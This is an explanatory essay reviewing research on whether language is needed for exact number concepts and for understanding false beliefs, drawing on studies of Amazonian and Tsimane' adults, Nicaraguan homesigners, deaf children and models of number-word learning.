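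A single mistake with eight items might be a slip, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate where each person switched from exact matching to approximation. A person's answers should be mostly exact below that point and scatter around the right number above it.

The average switch point was 7 for low counters and 28 for high counters. The figure of 28 must be partly extrapolated, because a high counter who made no mistakes would have finished after lines of 20, 22 and 24. The low counters' results are more informative. None of them switched above 11, and only one person in the two groups had a switch point above their highest count.

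Indifference to exact numbers in Tsimane' culture can't explain this, since all 30 people belong to that culture. The people who could count higher may well have had more schooling, which could improve matching in other ways, but it's hard to see why schooling would produce a pattern in which some people match worse than they count but almost nobody matches better. Knowing the number words doesn't seem to be enough for exact matching. MIT News reports that mistakes began just below a person's highest count, at 13 or 14 for someone who could count to 15. But the highest switch point was 11, and some people in the group could count as high as 20, which suggests that a few switched well below their highest count.

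Pitt and colleagues conclude that language makes large exact number concepts possible. But the pebbles stayed in view throughout, so participants could have matched them one at a time by moving a finger or their eyes back and forth. Frank and colleagues point out that this method would also have worked for the Pirahã when the rows were at right angles. So the low counters who failed lacked a word for the number, but they also didn't use a wordless method that was available to them. This is good evidence that people rarely find another way to keep track of a number they have no symbol for, but it doesn't show that they can't.

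Edward Gibson, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the symbols could be fingers instead of words, as long as people have some independent way to represent the number. Young gives the example of an abacus, where patterns of counters stand for very large numbers without words.

### Counting with hands and feet

The Awetý of central Brazil count using both words and the body. Their expression for ten means roughly "our hands are complete", and the one for twenty means "our feet are complete". An earlier description credited the language with only five or ten number terms. But in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) report that all the speakers they asked to count reached twenty without hesitation, and none could go further. Linguists also once mistakenly thought that Jarawara, another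 Amazonian language, had no number words of its own, so claims that a language lacks numbers need careful checking.

Twelve speakers of Awetý and 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese matched sets of up to 20 wooden blocks. With rows in random order, the Awetý speakers were right 96% of the time and the Portuguese speakers 98%. On a harder task, participants heard a series of knocks and then put out a block for each one. The Awetý speakers were right 88% of the time and the Portuguese speakers 93%. Neither difference was statistically reliable, although a real difference could go undetected in groups this small. The Awetý participants had little formal schooling in mathematics, so people evidently don't need much of it to represent exact numbers up to 20. The Awetý participants often matched objects to their fingers, then looked at their feet for numbers above ten. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues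 did not test sets larger than 20, so we don't know whether Awetý speakers would start to approximate when they no longer have words for the numbers.

### Homesigners among people who count

Having fingers doesn't mean that someone will invent counting. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) tested adult homesigners in Nicaragua, who live among people who count and who use money themselves. The homesigners held up fingers to tell others how many things they had seen, but above three they often held up the wrong number, though it was usually close. In the matching tasks, as Quam and colleagues summarize them, the homesigners did well with sets of up to three objects that stayed in view and much worse with larger ones. They also had trouble with small sets when the objects were hidden, or when they had to repeat a series of knocks.

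This is strong evidence against the idea that the Pirahã fail only because their culture has no use for exact numbers. Homesigners have good reason to care about exact numbers and constantly see other people using them. But besides lacking number words, they have had little schooling and few detailed conversations about anything.

In *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas (2011) gave matching and counting tasks to 10 hearing adults and 30 deaf adults. The deaf adults all lived in the same numerate society but differed in whether they could count. Those who had not memorized a sequence of number symbols had trouble reproducing exact quantities, even if they used Nicaraguan Sign Language. The sequence did not have to be the standard one, and some people had learned to count as adults. So a person can have a language and live among people who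 count, and still be unable to keep track of exact numbers. People also seem to need a memorized list of symbols in a fixed order.

### Australian children who used space instead of words

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Brian Butterworth and colleagues (2008), who tested young children in Australia's Northern Territory. The children spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, neither of which has words for high exact numbers. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group* reports that they did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne on tasks that people can solve with or without number words. But the Northern Territory children relied on spatial strategies, which the Melbourne children rarely used because they relied on language.

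A child who remembers where each counter was and rebuilds the pattern will put out the right number of counters without representing that number. Similarly, when Gordon spaced the batteries unevenly, his participants did almost perfectly with sets of seven to ten, probably because they saw the row as several groups of two or three and copied each group. Each group was small enough for parallel individuation, so they didn't have to represent the total.

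This reply accounts for much of the Australian result, but not all of it. Spatial strategies let people remember an exact quantity without number words, which the Pirahã did not manage when the row was hidden. If a person could use such a strategy for any arrangement and compare the result with a series of sounds, it would be hard to deny that they had a representation of exact number. But spatial patterns are awkward to compare with sounds, and they quickly become difficult to remember as the set grows. The children were also young, so the results don't show whether they would have kept up with the Melbourne children once those children became fluent at counting. The results are good evidence that people can solve small exact-number tasks without number words, but weaker evidence that they can represent any exact number without symbols.

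### Deaf children and small sets

Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign usually start learning their first language late. Santos, Brownell and colleagues (2023), in *Language experience matters for the emergence of early numerical concepts*, compared 14 deaf preschoolers who were learning spoken English with 46 hearing children of about the same age. When the researchers asked for a particular number of objects, up to eight, the largest set the deaf children could reliably produce averaged 4.1 objects, compared with 5.2 for the hearing children. The deaf children were also worse at judging which of two arrays had more dots, answering 69% correctly compared with 83% for the hearing children.

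Santos and colleagues then replaced each deaf child's age with their "hearing age", the time since they first got a hearing aid or cochlear implant. The differences in number skills disappeared, but the difference in vocabulary remained. A deaf child with three years of access to speech did about as well on number tasks as a hearing three-year-old. Vocabulary did not predict number skills once the researchers took hearing age into account. They suggest that children benefit from the wider experience that language gives them, such as listening to adults talk about numbers.

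The study included only 14 deaf children, so it could easily have missed a remaining difference in number skills. The researchers also did not collect data on family income or parents' education, which are linked to early number skills.

The dot task is meant to measure the approximate number system, which shouldn't need language. Children who understood the word "more" did better on it, but seven of the nine who failed a test of the word still scored above chance. So children can compare the dots without knowing "more", even if knowing it helps them score well.

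Quam and colleagues tested whether learning language late affects how children represent sets of only two or three objects, and expected that it would not. They tested 153 children aged three to seven: 57 hearing children, 27 deaf children who had learned American Sign Language from birth, and 69 deaf children who had gained access to English or American Sign Language later. An experimenter dropped balls one by one into the head of a wooden elephant, and either all of them or all but one rolled out of its trunk. The child had to say whether to congratulate Mr. Elephant or help him sneeze out a stuck ball.

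The analysis used only two trials per child, one in which two balls went in and two came out, and one in which three went in and two came out. The odds of getting both right were about 2.6 times as high for children with language from birth as for those who got it later. It made no difference whether the language was signed or spoken, which suggests that the cause was late language and not deafness. The early group came from better-off families on average, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Children who understood the cardinal principle, that the last word in a count gives the number of things in the set, also did better, but this didn't account for the whole effect of early language.

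This is a problem for the claim that small sets need no language, but there are reasons to be cautious. A child who guessed had a one in four chance of getting both trials right. In an earlier study with the same elephant, 17 hearing children scored almost perfectly on small sets, including those who did not yet understand the cardinal principle, although they had all practiced similar games first. The children who learned language late may also have found the instructions harder to follow, and they may have had weaker working memory, which other studies have linked to late language and which Quam and colleagues did not measure.

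Language can't be necessary for parallel individuation, since infants and fish have it. Late exposure to language might still change how the system develops, or it might leave the system intact but weaken the memory and attention a child needs to use it on hidden objects. The homesigners' results fit the second possibility better, because they did well with two or three objects in view but had trouble when the objects were hidden. Quam and colleagues suggest tracking children's eye movements instead of asking them for an answer. If children who got language late still looked for the missing ball, their trouble would be with answering the question rather than keeping track of the balls.

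## How do children get from counting to the idea of number?

Adults who know more number words can usually keep track of larger exact quantities, but memorizing the words is only a first step. American children typically start reciting "one, two, three" at about age two, and many get to "six" or "ten" before they know what any of the words mean. If someone asks one of these children for three toys, she just hands over some toys.

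In the standard test, Give-a-Number, an experimenter asks a child for a particular number of objects. In the version that *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities* describes, the child has ten rubber ducks and a blue plate for a pond. The experimenter asks for one duck in the pond, then says "Is that one duck?" and invites the child to count and make sure. After a correct answer, the experimenter asks for one more duck than before, and after a mistake, one fewer. Scoring has to allow for lucky answers. In *Does Grammatical Structure Accelerate Number Word Learning?*, Marušič, Žaucer and colleagues (2016) credited a child with knowing "two" only if she gave two objects at least two-thirds of the times she was asked for two, and if she had been asked for two at least two-thirds of the times she gave two. The second condition excludes a child who gives two objects whatever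 the request.

Children learn the meanings of the first few number words one at a time and in order. A child who knows only "one", called a one-knower, gives one duck when asked for one and some larger number when asked for anything else. Six to nine months later she learns "two", and several months after that "three". Some children then learn "four". At about three and a half, children suddenly become able to give five, six or eight ducks, and they do it by counting out ducks until they reach the right word. They now understand the cardinal principle, which is that the last word in a count tells how many things there are.

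Children seem to know that the higher number words have something to do with quantity before they know what each one means. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, children who did not know what "four" meant still pointed to the picture with several balloons when she asked for four balloons, but not when she asked for "blicket" balloons. Children later learn the meanings of the remaining words in their count list all at once. If they learned number words only by hearing each one used with sets of the right size, they should learn "five", then "six", and so on.

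### Carey's bootstrapping account

Susan Carey tries to explain this leap with her theory of bootstrapping, the process of filling in placeholders introduced in the first section. In Carey's (2004) account of the positive integers, the child starts with a memorized list and knows that "five" comes after "four" but not what either word means.

The child then gives meanings to the first few words using parallel individuation. For each word, she stores a model of a set in memory, with one item for "one" and two items for "two". To check whether "two" applies to a group of ducks, she pairs each duck with an item in the model. This would explain why children stop learning the words one by one at "three" or "four", since parallel individuation can't hold a larger model.

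Next, she notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set, at least from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three". Finally, she guesses that this holds for the whole list, so each word refers to sets with one more object than the word before it. All the words she has memorized then get exact meanings at the same time.

The theory gives the community an essential role, because children don't invent the counting list. But it is vague about how a child notices the match or why she draws this conclusion rather than another.

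### Choosing among small programs

*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) makes the idea precise with a computer model of a child who hears number words used with sets of objects. Each possible meaning for the words is a small program that takes a set and returns a word. The programs are built from simple operations that a two- or three-year-old can plausibly perform: recognizing a set of one, two or three, taking an object out of a set, making an if-then choice, and finding the next word in the memorized list. A program can also use itself as a step, which is called recursion.

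One such program gives each number word a separate meaning. It returns "one" for one thing, "two" for two, "three" for three, and nothing otherwise. A child who used it would be a three-knower. The recursive program also returns "one" if there is one thing. Otherwise it sets one thing aside, finds the word for what is left, and returns the next word in the counting list. For four ducks, it removes ducks until one remains, which gives "one", and then moves forward one word for each duck it removed, through "two" and "three" to "four".

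The model compares programs using Bayes' rule:

probability of a program, given the examples ∝ starting probability of the program × probability of the examples if the program is right

Shorter programs have higher starting probabilities, and using recursion lowers that probability further. For the second term, the model assumes that people usually say the word the right program would return, but sometimes say another. If a program returns nothing, every word in the list is equally likely. A program therefore scores highest when it returns the right word, lower when it returns nothing, and lowest when it returns a wrong word, so having no meaning for "five" scores better than having a wrong one.

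An invented example shows how the recursive program can become more probable than the list of separate meanings. Suppose it is eight units longer than the list, including a penalty for recursion, and each extra unit halves a program's starting probability. The list then starts 2⁸ = 256 times as probable. Suppose also that the child knows ten number words, and that the correct word has a probability of 80% under any program that returns it. For sets of one, two or three, both programs return the same word, so these examples don't change the odds. But when someone correctly calls a set of five "five", that word had a probability of 80% under the recursive program and only 10% under the list. Each such example improves the recursive program's odds by a factor of eight.

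| Larger sets the child has heard counted correctly | Odds of the recursive program against the list |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 256 |
| 1 | 1 to 32 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 |

The child starts to prefer the new program at the third example, and it gives her the meaning of every word in her list, including words she has never heard anyone use for a set.

Piantadosi and colleagues gave their model number words at the frequencies found in recordings of speech to young children, with some random errors. "One" is by far the most common, and words above "three" make up only about 12% of the total. The model went through the one-knower, two-knower, and three-knower stages, then switched to the recursive program. After 200 examples, this program scored far above the alternatives.

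The order in which the model learns the words follows from their frequency and the penalty on longer programs. The timing of the leap is less impressive, because it depends on a separate penalty for recursion that the researchers chose. Without that penalty, the model makes the leap soon after learning "one", since the recursive program is not much longer than a two-knower's. But a very wide range of recursion penalties gives roughly the right pattern.

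Riley, Savelson and Singh (2023), in *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning*, tested how much the result depends on the model's starting operations and word frequencies. The model still found a correct counting program in seven of the 11 variations they tried. But they report that it passed through the stages seen in children in only one of them, which added an operation for recognizing sets of four. When they removed the operation for sets of three, the three-knower stage disappeared. Their searches were much shorter than the original ones, so the model may have failed in some cases only because it needed more time. Still, the model reproduces the stages partly because its builders assumed that children can recognize sets of up to three.

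Researchers could test another difference between the model and Carey's account. In Carey's account, a child could work out how counting represents number by comparing "one", "two" and "three", without hearing anyone use a higher number. In the model, a child who heard only those three words would always remain a three-knower, because the simpler program would explain everything she heard. Both accounts require children to have memorized the number words in order. If children learned the words in alphabetical order but with their usual meanings, the model's recursive program would return the wrong words.

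### Does the induction presuppose the numbers?

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, argue that Carey's final step can't give a child the natural numbers. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both conclude that the next word always means one more. Fran then learns the usual words, but a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan to start again after "nine", so she calls ten cookies "none", eleven "one" and twelve "two". Jan follows the same rule as Fran, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie, but she has only ten numbers, which repeat in a cycle.

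Rips and colleagues object that "the next word" has no meaning beyond the words a child has memorized. To rule out Jan's system, a child would have to know that the list has a first word that never comes up again, that no word follows two different words, and that every word can be reached by counting up from the first. These are essentially the axioms that define the natural numbers, so a child who knew them would not need bootstrapping.

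Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, reply that the story gives the twins the wrong starting point. A child who has learned "two" knows that it means exactly two, and not two or twelve or twenty-two, so she can't accept Jan's system without giving up that knowledge. In *Do children learn the integers by induction?* (2008), Rips and colleagues answer that children often revise the meanings of words. For example, they may first use "shoe" only for shoes that nobody is wearing. Rips and colleagues also describe a system that leaves the small numbers alone and loops from "nineteen" back to "ten". They quote a six-year-old from earlier research who believed that numbers went up to "million and ninety-nine" and then started again at zero.

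The program-learning model answers part of this objection. It can represent circular systems, and it learned one in which six things are called "one" when Piantadosi and colleagues trained it on examples labeled that way. It doesn't learn such systems from ordinary examples, because they need longer programs and predict the wrong words for large sets. So a child doesn't need to know the axioms to prefer the usual meanings. However, Riley and colleagues point out that the model seems to presuppose the idea of a number's predecessor, since it can already remove one object from a set and work out what is left. Piantadosi and colleagues also concede that the model doesn't explain how children learn that the next word is always a new one.

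The remaining objection concerns numbers beyond the end of the child's list. Margolis and Laurence note that someone can have the concepts of three and seven without the general concept of a natural number, just as they can without the concept of a prime. Bootstrapping could therefore give a child who counts to nine an exact concept of seven, even if she doesn't know how the numbers continue after nine. This would fit the Tsimane' adults in the previous section, who seldom matched quantities exactly beyond the highest number they could count to.

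### Are the principles of counting innate?

Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel gave a very different account in 1978. According to *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations* (Le Corre and Carey, 2008), they proposed that correct counting follows the cardinal principle and two others: the words always come in the same order, and each object gets exactly one word. Gelman and Gallistel later argued that children are born with a nonverbal way of counting that already follows such principles, and with an ability to get from any number to the next. On this view, a child learning to count is only discovering that the words "one, two, three" do the same job as her innate system.

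This avoids the problem of Fran and Jan, because the child would have the structure of the natural numbers from the start. It also explains why she learns the meanings of the remaining words together, since she would do so once she saw how the two systems match. But if she already knows how counting works and can recite the list, it is puzzling that she spends roughly a year learning "one", "two" and "three" separately, and that she doesn't count when someone asks for five ducks. Perhaps she has the concepts but is slow to work out which words go with them, and some experiments suggest that children understand counting earlier than Give-a-Number indicates.

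Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge Language and Number*, warns against settling by definition whether the concept of natural number is innate. Many researchers say that a child has this concept when she understands that each word in her counting list means one more than the word before. But children have to learn number words, so on this definition the concept could not be innate, whatever the experiments found.

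Evidence from outside the word-learning tasks is therefore more useful. Piantadosi and colleagues cite a finding that children who hear more talk about number know more number words, even after researchers adjust for family background. That fits their model, but a child with innate number concepts would also need to hear the words to learn them. The Nicaraguan homesigners are harder to explain if number concepts are innate. An innate way of counting exactly should have helped them hold up the right number of fingers for a set of five or six.

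### Counting correctly without a general rule

Both bootstrapping and the innate account suggest that a child who passes Give-a-Number has understood something general about numbers. One way to check is to tell a child that a box contains four toy frogs, add one more and ask whether there are now five or six. She can answer without counting if she knows that adding one object always takes you to the next number (the successor rule).

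Many children who count correctly can't reliably tell how the numbers they say compare in size. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, tested 84 children who had grasped the cardinal principle. They often did not know which of two numbers in their own counting list was greater, or how much one number differed from the next. According to *Starting small*, children may know that adding one to five makes six but fail to work out that adding one to twenty-five makes twenty-six, even if they say those words in the right order when they count.

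Many Tsimane' learn to count much later than three- and four-year-olds do, which makes it possible to test whether children that age are just too young to cope with such questions. In *Procedures and principles of number*, Pitt, Schneider and colleagues found that some Tsimane' who could count sets correctly still had a poor understanding of the principles behind counting. How high they could count predicted their performance, but age and schooling did not reliably predict it. The researchers conclude that people learn about numbers piece by piece, not through a sudden insight.

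This is a serious problem for Carey's version of bootstrapping, in which the child comes to understand counting by noticing that one more word means one more object. A child who had noticed this about number words in general should be able to apply it to twenty-six. Piantadosi and colleagues can answer the problem more easily, because a recursive program can return the right word for every set without containing the successor rule. On this view, a child who learns to count has learned a procedure, and she discovers the general rule only later, by examining how her own counting works. In *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings*, Barner disagrees more sharply with Carey, arguing that children don't build the integers out of perceptual systems at all.

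*Counting to Infinity* reports that many American children judge by about five and a half that numbers never end and that it is always possible to add one. This is around two years after they typically learn to count sets correctly. The pattern in the number words may help. Pantsar (2019), in *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic*, points out that English speakers have to memorize the words up to "twelve" individually, but later words follow a pattern that people can extend. A child who sees how "twenty-one" and "thirty-one" work has a way to make new number words, which Fran and Jan lacked when they reached "nine". People don't need an idea of infinity to do arithmetic, though. The Maya calculated skillfully but do not seem to have had an explicit concept of infinity.

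### Slovenian grammar and the word for two

The grammar of a language can also give children clues about number. English distinguishes one button from several. Standard Slovenian also has a dual, a form for exactly two. In the Slovenian for "two red buttons are lying on the table", the noun, the adjective, the verb and the word for "two" all take the dual form. Some Slovenian dialects have largely lost the dual. Marušič and colleagues used this difference to compare children who lived in the same country and spoke nearly the same language. In the Give-a-Number task, the researchers asked for buttons without using any singular, dual or plural forms that might give away the answer.

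| Town | Dual in the local dialect | Children who knew "two" but not "three" | Children who knew at least "three" | Average highest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ljubljana | Yes | 49% | 31% | 6.5 |
| Slovenska Bistrica | Yes | 34% | 38% | 8.0 |
| Metlika | No | 29% | 41% | 7.8 |
| Nova Gorica | No | 18% | 54% | 6.8 |

The towns with the dual had more two-knowers, but this could be either because children there learned "two" sooner or because they took longer to move on to "three". The share of children who knew at least "two" was about 80% in Ljubljana and 70% to 72% in the other three towns. The difference was statistically reliable after the researchers adjusted for age and counting ability, but it came mainly from Ljubljana, where families tend to have more money and education. Children's understanding of the dual provides better evidence. In both towns with the dual, two-knowers understood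 it far better than children who did not yet know "two". In the other towns, children mostly learned the dual later.

The dual probably draws children's attention to pairs, which they can already represent, and so helps them learn the word for two a little sooner. It did not help them learn "three". The benefit doesn't seem to depend on much practice with counting. Children in a comparison group in San Diego could count to about 18 on average, but the share who knew at least "two" was slightly smaller than among the Slovenian children. Some languages have a special form for exactly three, but no known language has one for exactly four. This cutoff is close to the limit of parallel individuation, so these grammatical forms and the first few number words may well draw on the same early concepts.

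### Tsimane' children and school

The average American child learns "one" at age two or three, and the average Tsimane' child at five or six. Tsimane' children then go through similar stages, but more slowly. Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, studied 100 Tsimane' children aged 4 to 11 to find out why. To check whether the children were too shy to count aloud, the researchers first asked them to list things like friends or vegetables. They excluded the 11 children who added nothing to the experimenter's examples from the counting results.

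Children who could give four objects but not five could typically recite about 15 number words. They already had the list that bootstrapping requires, so not knowing the words can't be what held them back at this stage. Children who could give no more than three objects usually recited few words beyond the three that the experimenter said to get them started. Many with no schooling recited no further words at all but could still give one or more objects correctly. American children memorize a long list before they learn the smallest numbers. Children can evidently learn those numbers without doing so, but they seem to have a long list by the time they learn the larger numbers.

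Both skills improved sharply at around age seven, when Tsimane' children usually start school. Although only 4% of the children spoke Spanish well, 59% counted better in Spanish than in Tsimane', probably because their teachers used Spanish numbers. Most of the children also hear little speech from their parents, less than a minute per hour of daylight by one estimate. Boni and colleagues conclude that schooling matters more than age, but acknowledge that the two are hard to separate and that parents who know more mathematics may be more likely to send their children to school. But school can't be the only route, as the Awetý adults in the previous section show.

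## Does understanding false beliefs depend on conversation?

Children can't see beliefs the way they can see three ducks when somebody says "three," so they have to learn about them some other way. Conversation is an obvious candidate, because people say what they think, disagree, and later find out that they were wrong. A hearing child overhears this every day, but a deaf child whose family doesn't sign can see what people do and still miss most of what they say about why.

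Psychologists usually test the understanding of false beliefs with two kinds of task. In the unexpected-transfer task, a character called Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves the room, and then another character, Anne, moves it. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the object when she comes back, and the right answer is where she left it. In the unexpected-contents task, a child finds pencils inside a familiar sweet box, then has to say what a friend who has only seen the closed box would think it contains. Most hearing children start to pass at about four or five. Younger children tend to answer with what they know to be true, so they say Sally will look where the object is now.

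The test has to involve a false belief because a child can predict what a well-informed person will do without thinking about beliefs at all. If Sally had watched Anne move the object, the child could answer correctly just by knowing where the object is. Experimenters also ask control questions, such as where the object was at the start, to check that the child followed the story. Even so, a child who gives the wrong answer may understand false beliefs but misinterpret the question, or be unable to stop herself from naming the object's real location.

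### Late and native signers

In 1995, the psychologists Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave two versions of the unexpected-transfer task to 26 severely or profoundly deaf Australian children whose average age was 10 years 7 months. Only 35% passed both, although an interpreter signed the questions and the children's nonverbal intelligence was in the typical range. Meristo and Surian (2025) point out in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* that two of the children had deaf parents who signed, and both did well. This detail led to the next study.

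Peterson and Siegal then compared late signers, who had hearing parents and were first exposed to sign language after early childhood, with native signers, who had a deaf signer at home. They used the two standard tasks and a third, in which a mother goes to find ribbons to match her daughter's yellow dress and the girl changes her dress while her mother is gone. The child being tested has to say which ribbons the mother will bring.

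| Group | Children | Average age | Tasks passed (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late signers | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Native signers | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf children who used speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Autistic children | 22 | 9 years 6 months | 1.59 |
| Hearing children | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The late signers did worse than hearing children half their age, but the native signers did not, so deafness alone can't be the cause. Teachers rated the deaf groups' language as about equally good, which suggests that the late signers did worse because of what they had missed earlier, although a five-point teacher rating is a crude measure. In *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism*, Peterson and Siegal summarize 11 studies with similar results, in which deaf children from hearing families generally did no better than autistic people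 of similar mental age.

Children who have a language from birth may still need continued conversation to develop their social understanding. Meristo and other researchers gave eight tests of social understanding, some harder than the standard tasks, to 61 deaf children in Estonia and Sweden, most around 12 years old. Native signers at schools that taught in both sign and speech averaged 6.59 out of 8, as good as hearing children. Native signers at schools that relied on speech and lip-reading averaged 4.46, no better than late signers. The researchers didn't choose which child went to which school, and the two groups of native signers had only 11 and 13 children. But a lack of grammar or vocabulary in infancy can't easily explain the difference between these groups, since all the native signers had signing parents.

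The language of the test can't fully explain why late signers do worse on false-belief tasks. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) included tasks that used very little language in their study of 176 deaf children, and deaf children of hearing parents were still behind. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, add that the children's vocabulary and grammar predicted their scores even though they hardly needed either to understand the task.

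### Signers and homesigners in Nicaragua

Deaf people in Nicaragua have started learning their first language at almost any age, which allows a comparison that is hard to find elsewhere. Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 22 students at a school for deaf people in Bluefields. Eleven had started learning Nicaraguan Sign Language between the ages of 5 and 10, and the other eleven between 12 and 33.

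In one test picture, a boy is fishing and reeds hide what is on his line. The participant lifts a flap and sees an old boot, then chooses a picture to go in the boy's thought bubble. Someone who understands that the boy is mistaken will choose the fish. All 22 participants answered correctly when the boy really had caught a fish. On the false-belief trials, 10 of the 11 early learners passed, compared with 4 of the 11 late learners. The number of years participants had been signing made no clear difference.

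Morgan and Kegl conclude that age ten is a crucial point, after which a lack of language can do lasting damage to the ability to understand false beliefs. The three people who had started learning a language at 12 or 13 all failed the test, but all three who had started at 14 passed, as did one who had started at 29. These results don't show a sharp cutoff at ten, although an early start clearly helps.

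The same people also retold a silent cartoon about a man who sees a rich woman drop some banknotes and can't decide whether to keep them. Out of 8 possible mental states, the early learners mentioned 6.6 on average and the late learners 5.6. The late learners could describe wanting, doubting and deciding. But of the eight people who failed the false-belief task, only three mentioned that the woman didn't know she had dropped the money, and only two mentioned that a beggar later took it without the man noticing. Their difficulty therefore seems to be with understanding ignorance and deception more than minds in general.

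The first cohort of signers in Managua started signing as children, but their language was then so new that it had few signs for mental states. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested eight first-cohort and ten second-cohort signers twice, two years apart. As Scientific American describes the task, participants saw pictures of a boy putting a toy under a bed and leaving, and then of another boy moving it. They then chose a final picture that showed the first boy looking either under the bed or in the new place. At the start, first-cohort signers used few mental-state signs and did badly, despite being adults with many years of social experience. Over the two years, those who came to use more of these signs also got better at the task.

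This is some of the best evidence that language matters, because the same people improved as their language did. It also suggests that adults can still learn to understand false beliefs. But nobody assigned the signers to learn new signs, so whatever exposed them to the signs for "know" and "think", such as longer conversations with younger signers, could have taught them about beliefs directly.

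Gagne and Coppola tried to remove almost all language from the task. The four adult homesigners who had no trouble working out what other people could see played a game. Each participant first chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies. Everyone chose the plate of four, tried to eat a cookie and discovered that those cookies were fake. They also tried to light a candle or cigarette with a matchbox that turned out to contain a key. Then a newcomer came in to play the same game, and participants earned money for predicting what he would choose.

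| Group | Predicted he would choose the fake cookies | Predicted he would expect matches |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies and use the matchbox with the lock, as if he already knew what they knew. Once he had discovered the tricks, they predicted his choices correctly. So they weren't guessing, and they understood the game and remembered what was in the matchbox, but they didn't allow for his ignorance.

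The hearing group makes this result harder to interpret. These farm workers in rural Nicaragua had spoken Spanish all their lives, yet at least half of them failed each test. They surely know that people can be mistaken, so they must have failed for some other reason, and the homesigners could have too. If each homesigner had the same 50% chance of passing the cookie test as the Spanish speakers, all four would fail about one time in 16, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. Gagne and Coppola also note that the experimenters were hearing. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things without any visible way of having learned them, and may come to expect this.

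Five of the six first-cohort signers had taken a version of this test ten years earlier, and they had not improved. This seems to conflict with the progress that Pyers and Senghas observed. Perhaps the cookie game is harder than choosing the end of a picture story, or perhaps the signers had learned to handle only one kind of false belief.

### What a brain region responds to

If learning language late only made false-belief tests harder to follow, it should not change how the brain handles stories about minds. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure* (Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2020) tested this with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The researchers looked mainly at the right temporo-parietal junction, a region behind and above the right ear. In adults, this region responds strongly to stories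 about what people believe or want and much less to other facts about people, whereas in young children it responds to both.

The researchers recruited 33 children aged 4 to 12 who were fluent in American Sign Language. Twelve of them had first met it late, at ages from three months to seven years. In the scanner, children watched a signer tell stories about mental states (a pirate thinks that gold is buried behind a house), social facts (two girls play on the same soccer team) or physical events. The researchers then calculated

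selectivity = 100 × (mental − social) / (mental − physical)

where each word stands for the region's response to that kind of story. A score of 100 means that the region treats social facts like physical events, and a score of 0 means that it treats them like mental states. Native signers averaged 55 and delayed signers 25. The difference arose because the delayed signers' brains responded more to the social stories, not less to the mental ones, so these children probably did understand the stories about beliefs.

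Richardson and colleagues conclude that early language shapes the development of theory of mind. Their measurements suggest that the region specializes later in children who get language later. It is less clear whether this affects the children's understanding. Only eight of the delayed signers provided usable scans for this comparison, and the region's selectivity did not predict how well a child reasoned about minds. Delayed signers answered 80% of the signed questions about false beliefs correctly, compared with 82% for native signers. They did worse on the signed test as a whole, including on questions about moral judgment, where they got 70% right and native signers 91%. Among adults, the age of first exposure to sign language made no detectable difference to the region.

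One behavioral result also counts against the idea that wordy tests hide what children know. All the children, including the delayed signers, did better on false-belief questions when someone signed the story than when they only saw pictures. A story in words may make it easier to keep track of who knows what.

### What might conversation supply?

Language may have little to do with beliefs as such, and children may fail because they lack general processing skills, which late language could plausibly weaken. To say where Sally will look, a child has to keep two locations in mind and suppress the true one. Meristo and Surian cite studies in which native signers did as well as hearing children on tests of executive function, while other deaf children did worse. But de Villiers and de Villiers describe an earlier study of their own in which deaf children who used speech matched hearing children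 on executive function and still fell behind on false beliefs. Those children also did as well as hearing children at games of deception, which seem to demand plenty of self-control.

De Villiers and de Villiers have long favored a more specific proposal about grammar, that sentential complements give a child a way to represent something false without treating it as true. These are clauses that report what someone thinks or says. "Anna thinks that the shop is open" can be true even if the shop is shut, whereas "Anna left after the shop opened" can be true only if the shop opened. Pictures can't easily represent false beliefs, because a picture of an open shop doesn't show whose idea it is or that it is wrong.

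To test the proposal, they followed 258 hearing children from mostly low-income families through a year of preschool. In the grammar test, a child might hear that a woman said there was a bug in her cereal, see that it was really a raisin, and be asked what the woman said. Younger children often answer "a raisin". By the end of the year, this test was the best predictor of how the children did on 14 false-belief questions, ahead of vocabulary. Together, the three language measures explained about 13% of the differences in children's false-belief scores, beyond what factors such as age and earlier scores explained. The inhibitory control measure had added only 1%, but most children had nearly perfect scores on it by then, so it could not have explained much.

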